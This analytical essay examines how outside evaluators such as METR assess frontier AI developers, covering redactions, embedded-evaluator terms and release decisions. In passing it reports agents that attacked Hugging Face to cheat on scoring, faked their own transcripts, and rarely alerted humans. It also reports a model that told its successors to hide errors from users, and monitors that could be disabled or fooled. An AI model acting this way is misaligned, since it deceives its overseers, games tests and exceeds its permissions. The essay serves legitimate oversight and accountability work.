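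Anthropic showed METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR had to consider their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR found them fairly small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, so readers know which passages they cannot check.

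METR objected to one redaction, Anthropic's explanation of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of computing power that takes better algorithms into account. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret. METR agreed with that decision, although the estimate was among the few redacted details that mattered to its assessment.

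METR could not directly verify the estimate. It tried to check Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also read the redacted evidence and questioned Anthropic about it, which is useful but falls short of verification. A LessWrong user later overstated these checks by writing in *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that METR had verified the claims that rested on this evidence.

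The questioning did lead Anthropic to correct one important error. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the published report would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

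METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but published three disagreements it considered significant. It thought Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without writing about them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognize tests had not distorted the results, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

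An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. According to METR, Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, and some of the remaining issues were new. A review should lead to improvements like these. But METR did not publish the draft, so readers cannot see what Anthropic originally got wrong or confirm that METR dropped issues only because Anthropic had fixed them.

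METR handled this better in 2026. It published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for the section on automated AI research in another Anthropic report. For the updated review of that section, METR could also draw on a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out.

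In February 2026, Anthropic also introduced a rule that an independent party must review one of its risk reports if the model is "highly capable" and the report is "significantly redacted" (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The reviewer must assess, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

This rule is narrow. According to Williams and Freund, a model counts as highly capable only if it could do the work of large groups of leading researchers, or speed it up enormously, in fields where rapid progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic could heavily redact a report on a model slightly below that threshold without triggering a review. It also decides whether its own redactions are significant.

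In April, Anthropic gave some of this control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board of directors. The trust can now request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has separate provisions on how reviewers are selected, when they work and what access they get. The trust's power to approve reviewers is a real check on Anthropic's choice if the trust is willing to use it.

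### What a redaction statement leaves out

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR the models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

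METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR notified the companies by sending them a draft, then made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. A company could leave the project without METR announcing its departure until it approved the use of its information.

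METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, no redacted information from any company was important to its conclusions. An evaluator that can refuse to sign such a statement, or can qualify it, has some leverage. If a developer removes something important, the evaluator can tell readers so, which may embarrass the developer more than the original passage would have.

The statement covers only redactions that would have affected METR's conclusions. METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it neither qualified the statement nor added a note about them. It also calls its decisions about what was relevant enough to mention "a subjective judgment call". Readers therefore can't tell from an unqualified statement how much the companies removed.

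The importance of information also depends on the questions the evaluator agreed to answer. In the Hugging Face report, METR notes that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigation covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, not the model's training. METR could answer its questions without publishing the removed context, but a researcher who wanted to know why the model behaved as it did might consider that context the most important part.

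A redaction statement also doesn't cover claims that the evaluator decided not to make. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR links these choices to its need for strong working relationships with the companies. Any careful author leaves out weak claims, but METR does not report leaving out flattering ones for the same reason. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, since a regulator with limited staff would want to know which company to examine first.

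### How two planned days at OpenAI became six

The Hugging Face incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Many of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other used a shared software system as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

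OpenAI announced that METR would help it carry out a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. They agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

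Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits.

| Visit | Main evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, with the full set of messages arriving late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to analyse them and the messages | Much clearer, but most of the relevant activity was still missing |
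| 15 and 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

After the first visit, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data but said it could proceed without the extra data if it described what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because gathering everything would have taken much more time.

During the second visit, METR measured the gap by taking 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the agent that had written the message in only three of those cases. In its own larger check of around 300 messages about the attack, OpenAI could trace only a quarter to the transcripts METR had. OpenAI then invited the investigators back to analyse a fuller set.

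METR's criticism of its own evidence thus led to more access. METR does not explain why OpenAI changed its mind, but OpenAI had seen a draft in which METR warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI may have preferred to supply the transcripts rather than have METR publish that warning. Showing a developer a draft can therefore improve a report as well as weaken it.

On the third visit, METR discovered that agents had learned to fake parts of their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. An earlier search for deception had missed this. METR found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, though only in small tests, and made it one of the report's three main findings. If the investigators had published after the two planned days, the public probably would not have learned about it from them.

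OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." METR reported no change of tone in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve. OpenAI may therefore have had more influence on the wording of this report, for which METR describes only a redaction right, than on the two it had to approve. The difference may be because this investigation was much longer and went through more drafts. Some of the edits may also have made the report fairer or easier to read, but METR does not list them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they did.

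OpenAI's redaction right was also unusually broad. It covered any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation, and almost everything about an incident inside a company is non-public at first. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR published no version of one excerpt, in which an agent considered whether faked records would help it cheat, because the excerpt was not among the 30 and METR was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

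The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read themselves. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR warned that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. These are reasons to treat some of the anecdotes with caution, although METR says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

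OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had seen several drafts of METR's report and used the investigation to inform its own. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism of the editorial terms is reasonable, but the criticism of access is less fair, since OpenAI gave METR far more data and time than it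 had originally planned.

### The wish to be invited back

METR refuses payment, but its risk assessments depend on companies giving it access. In its progress report for late 2025, METR planned to partner with AI companies to assess each one periodically, and told donors that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It tentatively plans to repeat the Frontier Risk Report in late 2026. METR writes each report knowing that a company unhappy with the report can decline to take part in the next one.

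The Hugging Face investigators were also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and METR says this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Even an evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again could have worried about this. The concern is legitimate, because the public might learn more from ten slightly softened investigations than from one blunt report followed by nine refusals. But readers can't tell how much a report has been softened to preserve access.

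An evaluator in this position has the most reason to give way on minor points. Dropping a marginal criticism does the public little harm and may preserve a useful relationship. Suppressing a major finding would defeat the purpose of having access, and would ruin the evaluator's reputation if it came out. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report fits this pattern. METR says it gave up supporting details and marginal claims but stands by its conclusions. However, small concessions can add up, and a report may leave readers with too favourable an impression of a company even if every claim in it is true.

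METR published serious findings in both 2026 projects. It concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to stop. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR said that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, and that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. In the Hugging Face case, METR reported that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope and that ethical doubts rarely limited what they did. It found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

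These findings make it hard to argue that METR hides bad news. But most of them concern how models behave, and METR had much less freedom to criticise a particular company's decisions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or investigation, so it could not determine in its report whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

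METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company's reasoning without losing access. METR published its disagreements with Anthropic in October 2025, and Anthropic gave it more unredacted material in 2026. But those disagreements were fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true as long as a company can refuse an assessment without serious consequences.

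## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator can follow up a strange test result by reading the training records or asking the engineer who ran the experiment. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, argue that such access lets outsiders examine things they can't learn by testing a model from outside, such as whether staff properly review alerts from a company's monitoring system. It can also be safer for the developer, because sensitive material stays in the building. But an evaluator on site will come across more secrets, some by accident, and may find improprieties that could harm the company's reputation or cause it legal trouble. The developer therefore has more reason than usual to control what the evaluator sees and publishes.

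The early trials were small. Charnock and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. Because OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, readers of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

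### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluation whether or not its competitors followed. His reason, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that embedded evaluators are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

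Within days, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but also that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that labs could protect sensitive information. An employee's access does not usually depend on a scope agreed in advance, so OpenAI's fuller statement described a narrower arrangement than Altman's phrase suggested.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

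### The October negotiations

In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

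The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The fear is plausible. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But an employee who watches evaluators at work may also hear what other employees tell them. A strict ban on working for two labs would also make evaluators harder to find, because few organisations can do this work. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

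Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until those firms had learned how its models work and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

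These replies limit the report's claims more than they refute them. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI described what it was seeking at the time Reuters asked, and that may have changed since 5 October. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also does not match the summer's monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

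On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into tiers, which differ in how much they can see and whether they need permission to publish.

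| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Middle | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions |
| Highest | METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

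Customer data is the easiest of these exceptions to defend. Legal privilege could matter more than it seems, since companies often have lawyers oversee the investigation of a serious incident, and incidents are among the subjects METR may report on. A model's architecture can also affect its safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR's team might have to discover this from the model's behaviour.

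Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic had asked METR for this kind of comment on its 2025 sabotage report, and METR now has a general right to make it. This goes further than saying whether redactions affected the conclusions, because METR could also criticise redactions that did not.

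The lowest tier is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own principles. According to Infobae, the company listed four conditions for evaluating the most capable models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not have that freedom, even though it had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report before it started reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

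Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Regulators also choose and send bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

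### Accenture's commercial ties

Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, before it announced METR. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, which is to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Reuters reported that month that the details of what evaluators like Faculty could see and how they would report were still unsettled.

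Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, whereas the nonprofits it is discussing pilots with would use their own funds. Accenture therefore seems to be the kind of evaluator that the open letter objected to. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could also damage Accenture's business with Anthropic.

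Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. Accenture's size would help with the problem Krell described, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Readers will need to know what Faculty may publish and how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. METR shows that a nonprofit can raise enough money to avoid taking payment from developers. In August, it reported obtaining commitments of about $71 million in six months. Smaller evaluators may not be able to do the same.

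### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

On 5 November, METR published a study of how fast AI development was accelerating inside Anthropic. The study shows what evaluators can achieve with deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the study's terms may have differed from the programme's.

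METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this figure very uncertain. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because METR included unreleased models, which an outsider could not have done.

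Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions, leaving the public to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Scripps News reported that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data, which makes its omission more serious.

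McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason here, because the methods that speed up Anthropic's research are both the best evidence for the acceleration and the most useful information for a competitor. It would be a much less convincing reason for removing details of an incident.

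The terms for METR's embedded team limit redactions to predefined categories, which sounds stricter on the developer than a general right to remove non-public information. Those terms might have kept more of this evidence in the report, depending on the categories. When Anthropic announced the tiers, it gave information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the categories include these, a study of the same subject by the embedded team could have much the same gaps.

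### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes long passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, which determines the evaluator's access. That access may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff.

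Apollo has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months examining four claims about whether OpenAI's models work against the company:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for its successors to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. It also reports that OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

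METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for success). It can set its own priorities within that run, examine checkpoints and monitoring records, and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

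Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Goodfire would probably have accepted if its main aim were to please OpenAI.

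### Redactions, approved contacts and attested statements

OpenAI cannot veto Apollo's reports. Apollo plans to publish two, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

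Apollo's phrase "may request" leaves some doubt about who decides whether something is confidential when the two sides disagree. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, describes the evaluators as publishing after OpenAI has redacted their findings, which suggests that OpenAI decides. The terms quoted by thezvi include no arbiter for such disputes, no deadline for OpenAI's review, and no date after which Apollo could publish without waiting for it.

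Transluce's terms seem stricter in one respect. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share any results, good or bad, about internal-only models with the public. Outsiders have the fewest other ways to test these models.

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

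Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for two weeks while the company was using a model internally. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses but Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, Apollo can publish the finding as its own, subject to redactions. If OpenAI refuses and there are no logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to its third claim. The quoted terms don't make clear whether Apollo could say what OpenAI had declined to attest to. If it couldn't, readers would know that evidence was missing but not that it concerned a disabled monitor.

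There is a reasonable case for attestation, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. METR's assurance checklists work in a similar way. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they say something the company would not have volunteered, and OpenAI has the most reason to decline to attest to those statements. The prospect of a published refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, and this may be Apollo's strongest protection.

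OpenAI also controls whom Apollo may talk to through a list of approved contacts, though evaluators can ask to speak to others. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These rules make it hard for an employee to tell Apollo about a problem without the company finding out. METR's proposal for private interviews would let employees speak to evaluators confidentially.

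The table compares the two programmes with METR's October proposals and the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues. A dash means the announcements as quoted, or the reports about them, state no term.

| Question | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's first phase | METR's October proposals | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed topic for each evaluator | — | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment |
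| Can they talk to staff? | Yes, much as a colleague would, apart from excluded subjects | Apollo: approved contacts, others only after involving OpenAI | Private interviews | The same access as staff doing similar work |
| How long do they have? | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Transluce six weeks, Apollo four months | — | Continuous access |
| When can they publish? | Without Anthropic's approval | Apollo: two reports, after any redactions | In a timely way | At least quarterly, in detail |
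| What can the developer redact? | Narrow categories defined in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence | — | Narrowly defined sensitive information |
| What can evaluators say about redactions? | Whether they were justified | Apollo: how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them | Openness about redactions | Whether they were material |
| What happens if the developer refuses access? | — | Apollo: it can list questions it could not assess | Openness about the limits | The developer gives the evaluator its reasons |
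| Who hears about serious concerns? | — | — | — | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the recommendations than OpenAI's, especially on scope and contact with staff. But these are the best terms Anthropic offers, so the comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor. Anthropic requires SecureBio to get approval for its whole report, a restriction that Apollo does not face at OpenAI.

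Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a response that states which recommendations it will adopt and how. Readers could then see whether the evaluation had changed anything. Without a published response, an embedded evaluator could report a serious weakness and never be able to tell the public whether the company had fixed it. METR and Redwood were in a similar position after the summer's monitoring review. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

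### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them said the company told them it was because of their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

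Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

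OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information on more than one occasion, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It described a "significant breach of trust" that the employees' public letter did not mention, but gave no details. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

Without those details, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, and it often has legal reasons to keep the evidence private. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person responsible for talking to evaluators without explaining what he had done wrong, and other employees would have no way to know which conversations were safe.

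This uncertainty can harm an evaluation even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An embedded evaluator depends on staff to explain what the records mean and point out what is missing, and frightened staff may not do either. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

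Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators announced in November. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives employees a clearer rule than they seem to have had before. But employees who are not on it may well decide it is safer to avoid the evaluators altogether.

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

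All three former employees saw the November announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. These critics have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but other researchers reached similar conclusions.

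Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The four project descriptions that thezvi quotes partly support her. OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who can provide context, but does not mention such access for METR.

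Access to Slack could reveal problems that nobody had put in a formal report and that an evaluator would not know to ask about. But it would not automatically produce good evidence. METR's November study of Anthropic drew on informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence.

thezvi makes a more basic objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the reason Amodei had given for having embedded evaluators in the first place. A team with perfect access to one training run could still learn nothing about whether OpenAI had skipped a required test before releasing a model.

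OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said it had developed its procedures with input from the evaluators. ITPro reports that the company presented the programme as support for its commitments under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

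OpenAI has a good argument for matching access to the task. A team that studies one training run does not need access to every company message, and a limited first project lets both sides find out what works. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called the arrangement with METR extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable first steps. The lack of an industry standard is a weaker defence, because Altman set a standard himself when he promised access like an employee's, and the first phase falls short of it.

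OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether access deepens. It should include more models, deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests, and information on how the results influence release decisions. As of 23 November, METR had not identified any report on its publications list as the work of an embedded team under either company's new programme.

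## Who decides whether a finding crosses a risk threshold?

Evaluators' findings can affect a release only through the developer's own decision procedure, however much access the evaluators have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure step by step. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, so the April 2025 version is probably still in force.

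OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, which may include outside evaluations. If the model has reached the High threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

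Evaluators have no vote on whether a finding crosses a threshold. The advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions and consider them as part of its evidence, and METR's recommendations on gpt-oss reached the group. But the framework doesn't give evaluators the right to present their findings to the group, learn what it recommended, or appeal to the board. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

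### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, took effect in February 2026. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it is going ahead with its models. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. An outside party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. None of these measures gives an evaluator a vote on a release, and Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

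Version 3.0 also has no threshold for hacking. CAISI used Claude Opus 4.6 to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software. That kind of finding could move an OpenAI model to High or Critical, but it would not count towards any threshold under version 3.0.

Google DeepMind's own staff assess the findings of outside testers. The groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 wrote their reports independently, and Google's experts then reviewed the data and rated the severity of the harms. A decision-maker who saw only those ratings would not have known whether the testers considered a finding more serious than Google did.

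*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks commonly left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, and they are based on companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

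### Why a score seldom settles the matter

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model could do in the real world, but a test can measure only something narrower.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | 350 virology questions |
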